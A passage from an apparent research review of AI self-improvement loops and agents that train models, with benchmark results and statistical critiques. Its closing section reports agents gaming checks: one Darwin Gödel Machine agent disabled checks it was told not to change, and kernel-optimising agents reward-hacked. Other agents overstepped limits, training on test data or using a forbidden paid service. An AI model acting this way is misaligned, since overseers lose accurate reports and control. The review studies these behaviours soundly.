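Some doubts about the separation remain. Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes by file and do not say how they treated files that both parts use. They also matched the number of rounds but not the number of tokens, so an evolved improver that reads its notes may have used more tokens per round.

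The new combinations do not resolve the format problem. The initial solver in the third row still starts from zero because the grader cannot parse its answers. The ablation is therefore good evidence that the evolved improvers are better at making a non-working grader work, but much weaker evidence that they are better at improving one that already works.

The advantage also shrank in a longer test, in which the improver could keep changing. After 200 rounds of mathematics grading, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), while runs that began with the initial hyperagent reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say the result supports the possibility of compounding, but they do not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement. The support is weak because the head start nearly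 disappeared.

### Good solvers and good ancestors

Running a swap test on every agent in an archive would take far too much compute, so most loops use an agent's own score to choose which agent to develop next. Work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding loop from 2025, provides evidence against this shortcut. Chen and colleagues report that its developers found an agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of its descendants.

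For example, agent X might solve 40% of its tasks and have descendants that average 38%, while agent Y solves 35% and has descendants that average 45%. A loop that always develops the highest scorer would develop X and miss Y's better descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine avoids this by scoring agents on their descendants' performance, and the growth score in Hyperagents serves a similar purpose.

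The finding weakens the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself. Programming skill probably helps with self-modification, but the agent must also diagnose failures to choose what to change, and a coding benchmark may not measure that ability.

The performance of an agent's descendants also depends on more than its improver. Agent Y's descendants inherit its solver as well as its improver, so they may do well because Y's code is easy to extend. The distinction hardly matters when choosing which agent to develop, because a better improver and more extensible code both help the loop. To find out whether Y is the better improver, researchers would still have to let X and Y work on the same starting system.

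## Tests of agents that improve models within a fixed budget

Most of the loops described so far rewrite a harness and leave the model's weights fixed, which limits how much they can improve. An agent that could train models well would not face that limit. In 2026 several groups tested whether agents can do this. They gave an agent a model or a training program, some graphics processors and a fixed number of hours, and scored the result.

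### One step of a possible loop

If I is the agent, M₀ the starting model and B the budget, the agent produces

M₁ = I(M₀, B),

and the test measures how much better M₁ is than M₀. In a sustained loop, M₁ would then become the agent, or part of it, and produce M₂. In nearly all of these tests, however, the agent is a large commercial model, M₀ is far smaller, and the test ends once the grader has scored M₁.

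Success at this step is necessary for a loop that works through training, because agents that can't produce a better model once can't do it repeatedly. It is not sufficient, because M₁ may be no better than M₀ at improving models, especially if the agent trained M₁ for something narrow such as school mathematics. Some gains also can't be repeated in later rounds, such as the large increase in score that can come from teaching a model the required answer format.

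### Post-training in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The agent gets one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access, and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. It gets no starter code or training data. If a judge model finds that the agent trained on test questions or submitted a different model, the run gets the base model's score.

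The overall score is a weighted average in which benchmark i has a weight proportional to

1/(score of the official assistants − score of the base models),

so benchmarks on which official post-training achieves little count for more. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over the four models. Function calling means writing correct commands for software tools.

| Models | Overall | Function calling | School mathematics | Graduate science |
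|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 8.5 |
| Base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 22.6 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 25.5 |
| Official assistants | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 36.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official assistants. But the base models often fail because they ignore the answer format. On the science questions they score 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Worked examples in the prompt raise their overall score to 18.1% without any training, and measured from that score, the agent closed only 15% of the gap. Its entire lead over the untrained models with examples comes from function calling. On four of the other six benchmarks, the agent's trained models did slightly or clearly worse than those untrained models.

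Agents beat the official assistants in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. Google had to produce a model that was good at many things, while the agent's model only had to be good at function calling. The comparison therefore shows that agents can do well on a narrow, clearly scored target, but not that they can match an expert team's work.

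These scores date from March 2026, so 23.2% is best read as a result for agents of that time. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares newer agents on the same benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rewriting the training algorithm

An agent can raise a model's score by finding better data or by training for longer, but neither changes how models learn. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that a self-improvement loop depends mostly on better training algorithms, because hardware limits how fast code can run and data is finite, while a better algorithm benefits every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

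The benchmark by Chi and colleagues consists of ten research repositories, each with its own training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one B300, a newer Nvidia processor, to rewrite the code, and can check its ideas with an approximate score that takes little compute. It submits only source code, which Chi and colleagues run from scratch for up to twelve hours. They score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent never had access to, and put the original code through the same procedure.

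The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each to a common scale on which 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. For a submission that beats the original, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original to a perfect result that it closed).

One task is to remove weights from a language model while keeping its predictions accurate. Accuracy is measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, and the distance is the logarithm of perplexity. A submission that lowers perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 lowers the logarithm from 3.98 to 2.79, which closes 30% of the distance and scores 0.37.

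Six systems, run at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Luna the lowest, 0.117. In 124 attempts (43%), the result was worse than the original algorithm.

The low averages overstate how far the agents fell short, because the top of the scale can't be reached on some tasks. For example, a perplexity of 1 would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. The 124 failures are better evidence of the agents' shortcomings, since they don't depend on where the scale ends.

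Two of the ten tasks, the weight-removal task and a board puzzle, account for about 70% of the total rise above 0.1. On the puzzle, the agents with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from trial and error, with imitation. They generated many boards, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to copy it. This is sensible but works only where a program can already find the best move. On weight removal, the original procedure makes a single pass without training. One successful submission added two stages of training, so part of its gain may come from the extra computation.

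Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 of the submissions by what the agent changed. In 141, the agent changed only run settings, such as the length, the learning rate or which saved version to keep, and these submissions averaged 0.126. In the other 122, which averaged 0.226, it changed how the model learns, for example the objective, the update rule or the training data. Stronger systems more often belong to the second group, so the difference partly reflects their skill, and Chi and colleagues do not present it as the effect of changing the algorithm.

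Agents tried bolder changes at higher reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Individual results were erratic, though. Claude Opus 5 solved the board puzzle perfectly at its three lowest settings but scored below 0.2 at its two highest. With only one attempt per setting and task, a single good idea can raise a system's average considerably.

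Rewriting an algorithm to work better on one task is still easier than finding a new method that others would adopt. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether agents can do the latter. An agent has to find a training method as good as one from a recent paper that its model has never seen. The method to match is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. Owen and Bye call the results early, and a comparison with one method cannot show how agents would fare against a typical paper. Agents have also done poorly on whole research projects. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, expert reviewers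 rejected both papers that agents had written.

### Choosing the training data

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) fixes the training algorithm and lets agents choose the data and a few settings. Four agents each try to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a mid-sized open model, on six benchmarks, with a nominal limit of 16 hours and $500 in training costs per run. After each attempt, the agent sees the score and the failures and may try again. Every attempt starts from the original base model, so the agent can learn from earlier attempts, but improvements to the model do not accumulate.

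| Benchmark | Base model | Weakest agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Graduate science | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Command-line tasks | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

In 20 of the 24 runs, the agent's chosen model beat the base model. The final evaluation reuses the tasks that the agent based its choice on, so it is only a partial check. Repeating the tasks does remove some lucky scores. For example, the model that Claude Sonnet 5 chose scored 64% on the science questions the first time and 52% the second time.

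The gains also came partly from a stronger teacher model. Whichever agent was in charge, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the example solutions and reasoning that the small model learned from. A laboratory's best model has no stronger model to learn from, so a self-improvement loop may not be able to improve it in this way.

Meng and colleagues emphasise how unreliably the agents used feedback. Of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78%) ended with a lower-scoring attempt, and the other five only equalled their best. This is weaker evidence of unreliability than it seems, because no search can end above its own best score, and an agent that gives up after several fruitless attempts will usually end on a poor one.

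Their more favourable figure is also weak evidence. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 searches, or 58%. In a null loop, luck alone would produce this result in 75% of searches with four attempts and 80% of those with five, and the median search had 4.5. Tied scores would lower these expected rates somewhat, but the count still gives no reason to think that feedback helped. The size of some gains does give reason to think so. On competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%, a gain far too large to be luck.

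Other tests also found that progress slows early. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turned research papers into 120 test environments and gave each of four models three working sessions. For the three stronger models, most of the improvement came in the first session. On the five research tasks in *ResearchGym* (2026), performance levelled off after about nine hours.

Meng and colleagues also ran one small trial that comes closer to self-improvement, in which Kimi K2.6 chose the data to train Kimi K2.6. Every trained version did worse than the untrained model, which scored 33% on a hundred SWE-bench Pro tasks. The trained versions' scores rose from 8% to 22% during the run.

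The best of these versions was one the agent had deliberately left almost unchanged, training it for a single step on one very short example. That should hardly affect the model, yet this version scored 11 points below the original. The gap may be chance, since it is less than two standard errors with a hundred tasks. But something in how the trained versions ran may also have lowered their scores, in which case bad training data would explain only part of the failure.

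### A loop over four rounds

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle contest, over four rounds that took several weeks. In each round, eight agents started from the same training code, which people had checked. One ran it unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the others tried different changes to the data or the training procedure. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search policy, the written instructions for the next round. People did not intervene after the initial setup.

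| Round | Development score | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original code) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87. This is strong evidence that agents can carry out a long, expensive post-training project without help.

In the third round, the development score rose by 0.09 and the leaderboard score by only 0.01. The agents had found ways to do much better on equation puzzles, the weakest category in the development tests, but this barely raised the leaderboard score. Under the search policy for the fourth round, the agents were to look for changes that might lower the development score but still raise the leaderboard score. The development score fell by 0.04, and the leaderboard score rose by another 0.01.

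Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery by the loop, because it changed what counted as evidence. However, the agent that rewrites the policy already had fixed instructions, written by people, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agent itself worked out what to do once the gap appeared.

The leaderboard score is also not an independent check, because the loop read the leaderboard after every round and used it to decide what to do next. The later gains are also small. Shi and colleagues report that by the second round, training runs varied enough by chance that they could no longer trust small gains in the development score. The results come from one campaign, with one model and one contest.

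The loop accumulated gains, with the leaderboard score rising from 0.80 to 0.86. But the trained model never took over from the agents that trained it, and no parallel run kept the search policy fixed, so the campaign can't show that the improver got better. Shi and colleagues argue that a system worthy of the name "recursive self-improvement" must at least be able to post-train a frontier-class model, and they claim to have met that requirement once. They do not read the result as evidence that recursive self-improvement is "solved or close to solved".

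### Anthropic's training-code task

One result looks much larger than any of these. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

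This speed-up factor depends on its baseline, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs. Agents gain much less when people have already optimised the code. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked for two weeks on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They used about 14,000 processor-hours, and the better one needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

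The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in which the best existing program trains an image classifier in 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not make it faster, so the testers gave them a slower program to start from. More generally, METR (2026) considers it plausible that agents can solve many textbook problems in AI research but cannot improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier.

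Anthropic's comparison between models is more informative than the factor, because the models are all given the same task. It shows that newer models are much better at this kind of optimisation than models from a year earlier, and now achieve far more than a person does in a working day.

### Why progress between models is not a self-improvement rate

The speed-up factor grew about 17-fold in eleven months, equivalent to doubling every 2.7 months. This is not the speed of a self-improvement loop, because Anthropic's staff, not Claude Opus 4, built Claude Mythos Preview, with growing help from Claude. The fast training code that each model wrote for the test did not produce the next model.

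The observed growth combines two factors,

17 ≈ h × a,

where h is the growth that people and additional computing power would have produced without AI assistance, and a is the further growth due to that assistance. If a were 1, AI would have contributed nothing, and the curve would look exactly the same as if h were 2 and a were 8.5. Testing each new model on the same task yields only the product. *PostTrainBench* scores have the same limitation. They rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, but this rise measures the progress of the whole company that made the models.

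AI assistance was probably not negligible. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But the share of code is a poor guide to *a*, because Anthropic also says that people are still much better than Claude at choosing goals, and one good choice of goal can matter more than thousands of lines of code. Similarly, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still describes people as "central to AI development".

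Estimating *a* would require comparing the progress of similar researchers with and without AI assistance. METR considers such an experiment very difficult to run accurately. Even a reliable estimate would describe people and AI working together, not a self-improvement loop.

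## What happens to growth when a limit is changed

No one can easily rerun a company's year without its AI assistants, but researchers can rerun a loop in a sandbox with one part removed. Papers call this an ablation and usually include it to show that each part of a system is useful. It also works as an experiment on limits. Removing the archive of earlier versions, for example, tightens the limit on what the loop may remember. The response to that limit is

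R = G(looser limit) − G(tighter limit),

where G is the audited gain and both sets of runs have the same starting system and budget. Most published ablations change something else along with the limit, so R usually needs some interpretation.

### What the loop may remember

Besides the paper review comparison mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues compared Hyperagents with and without its archive on robot rewards. They ran each version five times.

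| Version | Paper review, test score | Robot rewards, test score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Without archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| With archive | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

With five runs per condition, a 95% bootstrap interval for the median effectively spans the worst run to the best. The intervals do not overlap on either task, so every run with the archive beat every run without it. If the archive made no difference, the chance of this happening on any one task would be 1 in 252.

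Besides losing its memory, the restricted version always uses the newest agent as the next parent, even if that agent is worse than the one it replaced. A rewrite that damages the improver therefore also damages the rounds that follow. If 2% of rewrites did such damage, only 13% of 100-round runs would avoid it. Testing a loop that kept only its best version would separate the benefit of a long memory from the benefit of not having to build on failures. In a rough comparison from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a version that always built on the best agent achieved about two-thirds of the full gain on SWE-bench, which suggests that avoiding failures accounts for much of the benefit.

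### What may judge

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) loosens a limit that most loops keep, the fixed evaluator. The system divides a run into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent while the loop develops new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. A new evaluator takes over at the end of the epoch only if it does better than the current one on those examples.

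The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values plausible given its record. An evaluator right on 8 of 10 examples gets 0.53, and one right on 75 of 100 gets 0.67, so an evaluator doesn't win on a short lucky streak. After replacing an evaluator, the loop erases every score that the old one influenced.

In an ablation on writing research papers, a reviewer that was kept fixed ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers and could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. When the loop could replace its reviewers, they were 95% accurate on the labelled examples (with a margin of 10 points), compared with 78% for the fixed reviewer.

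In the main experiment, a panel of four model reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by the writer that evolved with changing reviewers, and 21.8% of papers by a writer from a fixed-reviewer loop that used about the same amount of search. One panel member came from the same run as the first writer. Without that reviewer, the first writer still leads, 42.0% to 25.7%. But the strictest reviewer accepted only 2% of the first writer's papers and 1% of the second's, and no human reviewers read the papers.

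The evidence from mathematical proofs is weaker. A panel of three graders gave the evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a human-engineered prover 4.07. One of the graders had evolved alongside the prover, and without its scores the lead disappears (4.03 against 4.08). That grader gave full marks to 60% of the evolved prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. For the human-engineered prover, each of the three gave full marks to 55%. Without the evolved grader, the evolved prover still scored higher than one from a fixed-evaluator loop (4.03 against 3.60), but the standard errors are about 0.4 and the evolved prover's search used four times as many tokens.

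On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the coder that evolved with a changing code reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the loop with a fixed evaluator. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 tasks or a multiple of 28. If there were 56, the lead would be four tasks.

This lead more likely comes from code that the coder and the reviewer share than from the reviewer's verdicts. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% changed shared code or both roles, so work on the reviewer could also improve the coder. The verdicts are an unlikely explanation because the loop had made only three of its 11 reviewer replacements when it generated the winning coder, and every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all patches, including those that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues say that such a reviewer gives the search almost no signal.

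The same system can change the tasks instead of the judge. In five searches, the loop designed rewards for a robot learning to walk, with an obstacle that grew as the search went on. Five other searches kept the original walking task. On the hidden jumping task, the average score was 0.365 with the obstacle and 0.306 without it. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without it. If the obstacle made no difference, both failures would still fall in the group without it two times in nine.

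### What the loop may edit

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) let a loop change the model's weights as well as its harness. A fixed improver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first rewrites the harness around an open model, gpt-oss-120b. When progress stalls, it switches to training a small set of weights added to the model.

| Task | Initial | Harness only | Harness and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
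| Choosing among 191 Chinese criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a kernel, microseconds | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Restoring missing gene-activity data, score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The response to the limit depends strongly on the task. Harness changes alone produced 80% of the total gain on the gene data and 64% on the criminal charges, but only about 13% of the time saved on the kernel.

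These figures reflect both the permission to train weights and extra computation, because weight training was added after the harness rounds. A fair test would give the harness-only loop the same additional budget. Hebbar and colleagues report no runs that change only the weights and no repeated runs. On the criminal-charges task, training also rewarded the model for accuracy on the test cases, so the 70.1% is a development score.

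### What feedback the loop receives

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the loop. In each round of their system, ELITE, a language model reads the agent's code, proposes seven changes and makes each one in a separate copy. Ordinary scripts check that the copies still run. The model then reads the working copies and writes a successor that combines compatible changes. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with one that told the agent whether the command had failed.

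The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines used scores on the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 |
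| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 |

Without scores, ELITE finished 1 to 3 points behind on SWE-bench Pro and well ahead on the two benchmarks that no loop had used. It also improved much faster on SWE-bench Pro, gaining 5.2 points per hour, compared with 0.6 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 1.8 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. A tighter limit can therefore raise the growth rate if it rules out a time-consuming step.

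ELITE differs from the other two loops in much more than its feedback, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of scores. Two of its ablations isolate it better. Both keep one of the seven copies in each round instead of combining them. In one, the language model chooses the copy by reading the code. In the other, the loop chooses the copy with the best score on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. With scores, the final result rose from 83.3% to 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 68% to 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but fell from 64% to 62% on Polyglot. These are single runs, but they suggest that scores helped mainly on the benchmark they came from.

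A self-improvement loop can apparently work without measuring how well its agents perform, but it still needs to check that their code runs. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks from ELITE, the final agents averaged 52.0% over the three benchmarks, below the initial agent's 62.7%. With the checks, the average was 76.1%.

### An argument that returns must diminish

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a general account of when loosening a limit can keep growth going. Their six-step argument concerns the reachable set, which is all the changes a loop can make.

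1. Every round t raises the quality of the system by at least some positive amount η(t).
2. While the reachable set stays fixed, quality cannot exceed a fixed ceiling B.
3. As on any capped scale, the gains then add up to at most B − V(0), where V(0) is the initial quality, and must shrink towards zero.
4. If every gain were at least some fixed amount c, quality after T rounds would be at least V(0) + cT, which eventually exceeds any ceiling. A loop can sustain such gains only if its reachable set keeps growing.
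5. Rewriting the harness can enlarge the reachable set while the model's weights stay frozen.
6. Frozen weights nevertheless impose an ultimate ceiling, the best quality that any harness could get from the model.

They conclude that freezing a model guarantees that growth eventually levels off, but not that it slows steadily until then. Steps 5 and 6 are assumptions. Escape also requires the reachable set to grow, but that growth isn't enough, since a loop can keep gaining new abilities that help less and less.

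The argument doesn't establish when growth will slow, and growth can accelerate for some time beneath a fixed ceiling. If quality can rise by only 0.3 more, a loop that gains at least 0.01 every round must stop within 30 rounds. But its gains could still double each round, from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and those four rounds would use up only half of the 0.3.

Step 2 combines two separate conditions. A fixed set of reachable programs implies a ceiling only if the quality of those programs is bounded, and some sets might contain an endless series of slightly better programs. Escaping the ceiling also requires a score with no maximum, since gains on a capped score must shrink even if the reachable set grows without end.

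### How the premises fare

The premise that every round brings an improvement is false for real loops. In one ELITE run, five accepted updates raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 86.7%, but the score fell twice in between. The argument still holds if V is defined as the best quality so far, which cannot fall.

Nearly all the scores in these experiments have a maximum, so the premise that quality is bounded holds for them by construction. When the fixed reviewer accepted every paper, the loop had reached the top of its scale, even though better papers were still possible. A stricter reviewer gave scores room to improve, but we can't tell from this whether it raised the quality the writer could ultimately reach.

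Diminishing gains are easy to find. The first accepted update in that ELITE run accounted for 21.7 of the 26.7 points gained. In the revision experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the stronger model's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 over three rounds. Neither pattern is specific evidence of a fixed reachable set. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at one company, the amount of code changed shrank from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next, and it shrank similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools.

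SIA's scores rose again once it could train weights, but the extra gain on the gene data came from two lines of code that round the restored counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The harness-only loop was already allowed to write those lines but never did. It stalled because the improver didn't propose them, not because it had exhausted the reachable set, so this gain isn't clear evidence that a larger reachable set restarts growth.

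The archive in Hyperagents raises a similar difficulty because it permits no new kind of edit, yet removing it nearly stopped growth in the median run. The archive could be said to enlarge the set of changes a loop is likely to find, but researchers would need to measure that set independently of growth. Otherwise, anything that speeds up growth would count as enlarging the set, and the argument would be circular.

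The assumption that a model's weights ultimately limit how far a system can improve is plausible but untested. Starting from the same harness, ELITE reached 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 45.6% with Qwen-3.7-Plus. The model clearly matters, but neither result shows that the loop had reached the highest score possible with that model's weights.

### Limits that vary by degrees

Hyperagents, the Red Queen Gödel Machine and SIA compare runs with a limit to runs without it. Two settings cannot show whether growth changes smoothly with the limit or only once the limit passes some threshold. For example, an archive of two agents might work almost as well as one of a hundred, or hardly better than none.

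Of these four systems, only ELITE was compared across several settings with repeated runs. Ren and colleagues varied how many separate changes the loop tries in each round and ran each setting three times. The last column shows the gain divided by the number of changes planned over ten rounds.

| Changes tried per round | Average over three benchmarks | Gain over initial agent, points | Gain per planned change |
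|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.5% | 7.8 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 74.8% | 12.1 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 76.1% | 13.4 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 75.6% | 12.9 | 0.14 |

As the limit on changes per round is raised, growth increases at first and then levels off, while the gain per change falls throughout. Given the numbers of tasks, each average has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the results for five, seven and nine changes are indistinguishable. The number of changes per round is a fairly mild limit, and none of the four systems varies memory, judging or editing rights by degrees.

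Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have designed, but not run, an experiment that would keep the model fixed while its harness gained abilities in four steps: no tools, running tests, searching code, and writing new tools that it keeps for later rounds. At each step, researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that at least one of many attempts solves. That share would be an independent but approximate measure of the reachable set. If it stayed the same at every step, the hypothesis that a better harness enlarges the set would fail for these tools.

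## How the systems behave towards their limits

Comparing growth under tighter and looser limits works only if the system stays within them, so researchers also need to measure how often and how seriously it violates them.

Reward hacking raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Underuse of the budget means stopping well before the time or money runs out. An action outside the permitted area involves data, services or other systems that the rules forbid. Researchers should count these separately because they affect a growth rate differently. Reward hacking inflates the rate, underuse usually lowers the total gain, and an action outside the permitted area may do harm without changing the score.

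### Counting violations

A count of violations means little without the number of runs. If researchers find no violations in n independent runs, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 26% for ten runs and 3% for a hundred.

The violation rate also depends on whether it counts violations or runs with at least one violation. Ten violations in a hundred runs could all come from one run or from ten different ones. The average is 0.1 per run either way, but the share of runs with a violation is 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. The share is usually better for comparing systems, because one violation often leads to others in the same run. Severity should be recorded separately, showing whether an attempt succeeded, whether it changed the score, and whether it affected anything outside the sandbox.

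To find out whether self-improvement changes behaviour, researchers have to test several versions from one loop on the same tasks under the same rules. These must include the initial system, because its language model may have broken the rules just as often before the loop changed anything.

### AIDE²'s reward-hacking rates

Srikanth and colleagues made such a comparison with AIDE², using a type of task that the loop had not used. Each agent had 20 steps to speed up kernels and saw only each kernel's speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

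| Agent | Reported rate | Cases out of 38 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 55% | 21 | 40–70% |
| Step 47 | 39% | 15 | 26–55% |
| Final (step 85) | 32% | 12 | 19–47% |
| Human-engineered | 39% | 15 | 26–55% |

The study gives no intervals. The intervals in the table treat the 38 cases as independent, so they are too narrow if the same kernel appears in several training programs. If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the initial and final agents about 7% of the time. The final agent leads the human-engineered one by only three cases, which is too few to establish a difference.

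The definition covers kernels that exploit the timing test as well as kernels written without any intent to cheat but tuned too closely to the test conditions. An agent that never sped up a kernel would score a perfect 0%, so the rate is best read alongside the number of kernels each agent improved.

Srikanth and colleagues say their results do not identify which rewrites lowered the rate. One candidate is an instruction that the final agent includes in every prompt for writing code. It reminds the model that hidden data will decide the score and tells it to prefer robust solutions. Repeating the 38 cases without this instruction would show how much of the decline it explains.

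The loop never measured reward hacking, but it selected agents using data hidden from them. Agents whose gains disappeared on that data were less likely to be kept, which may have favoured habits that also helped with kernels.

Srikanth and colleagues also point out that AIDE² repaired the faulty scoring script mentioned earlier instead of exploiting it. However, the fault lowered scores, so repairing it also raised the agent's score. A fault that raised scores would be a better test of conduct, because repairing it would lower the agent's score.

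### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues gave the loop a different goal. Their language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command, and the loop had 150 rounds to fix this. A set of checks scored each agent from 0 to 2.

The best genuine solution scored 1.67. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it left the fault in place and made the checks ineffective. It had been told not to change the code the checks relied on.

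The agents could not see the code that performed the checks. Zhang and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent when agents could see this code, but they give no counts. Hiding the code therefore seems to have reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. The researchers describe this agent as an example and do not say how many others did something similar.

The example matters more in a loop than in a single test because the Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers when selecting which agents to develop. The agent that defeated the checks therefore had an advantage over the one that had partly fixed the fault, and descendants of the higher scorer would inherit its altered code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks miss important properties, a loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations".

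### Rule-breaking when agents train models

In *PostTrainBench*, agents train small models for up to ten hours. The benchmark involves no repeated self-improvement, but it provides more runs. Rank and colleagues had a model judge inspect the code and data from each run. In an extended evaluation, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination (the use of test material in training), spread over five agents.

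Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, received 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14%. Eight of those flags came from one programming benchmark, although the runs were split evenly across seven benchmarks, with 12 on each. If no run received more than one flag, Opus 4.6 broke the rule in two-thirds of its runs on that benchmark and in 6% of its other runs. Adding or removing a single benchmark could therefore change the overall rate considerably.

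Rank and colleagues' results offer limited support for their suggestion that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and was never flagged, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored far lower and broke the rules. The agents also come from different companies, which may have trained them differently to follow instructions.

Stating a rule did not reliably prevent a system from breaking it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly wrote that it should avoid test data, but when the target was function calling, it trained three of the four base models on test questions, apparently having mistaken them for ordinary training data. In another run, it wrote after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use a certain paid service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training,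 it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still read.

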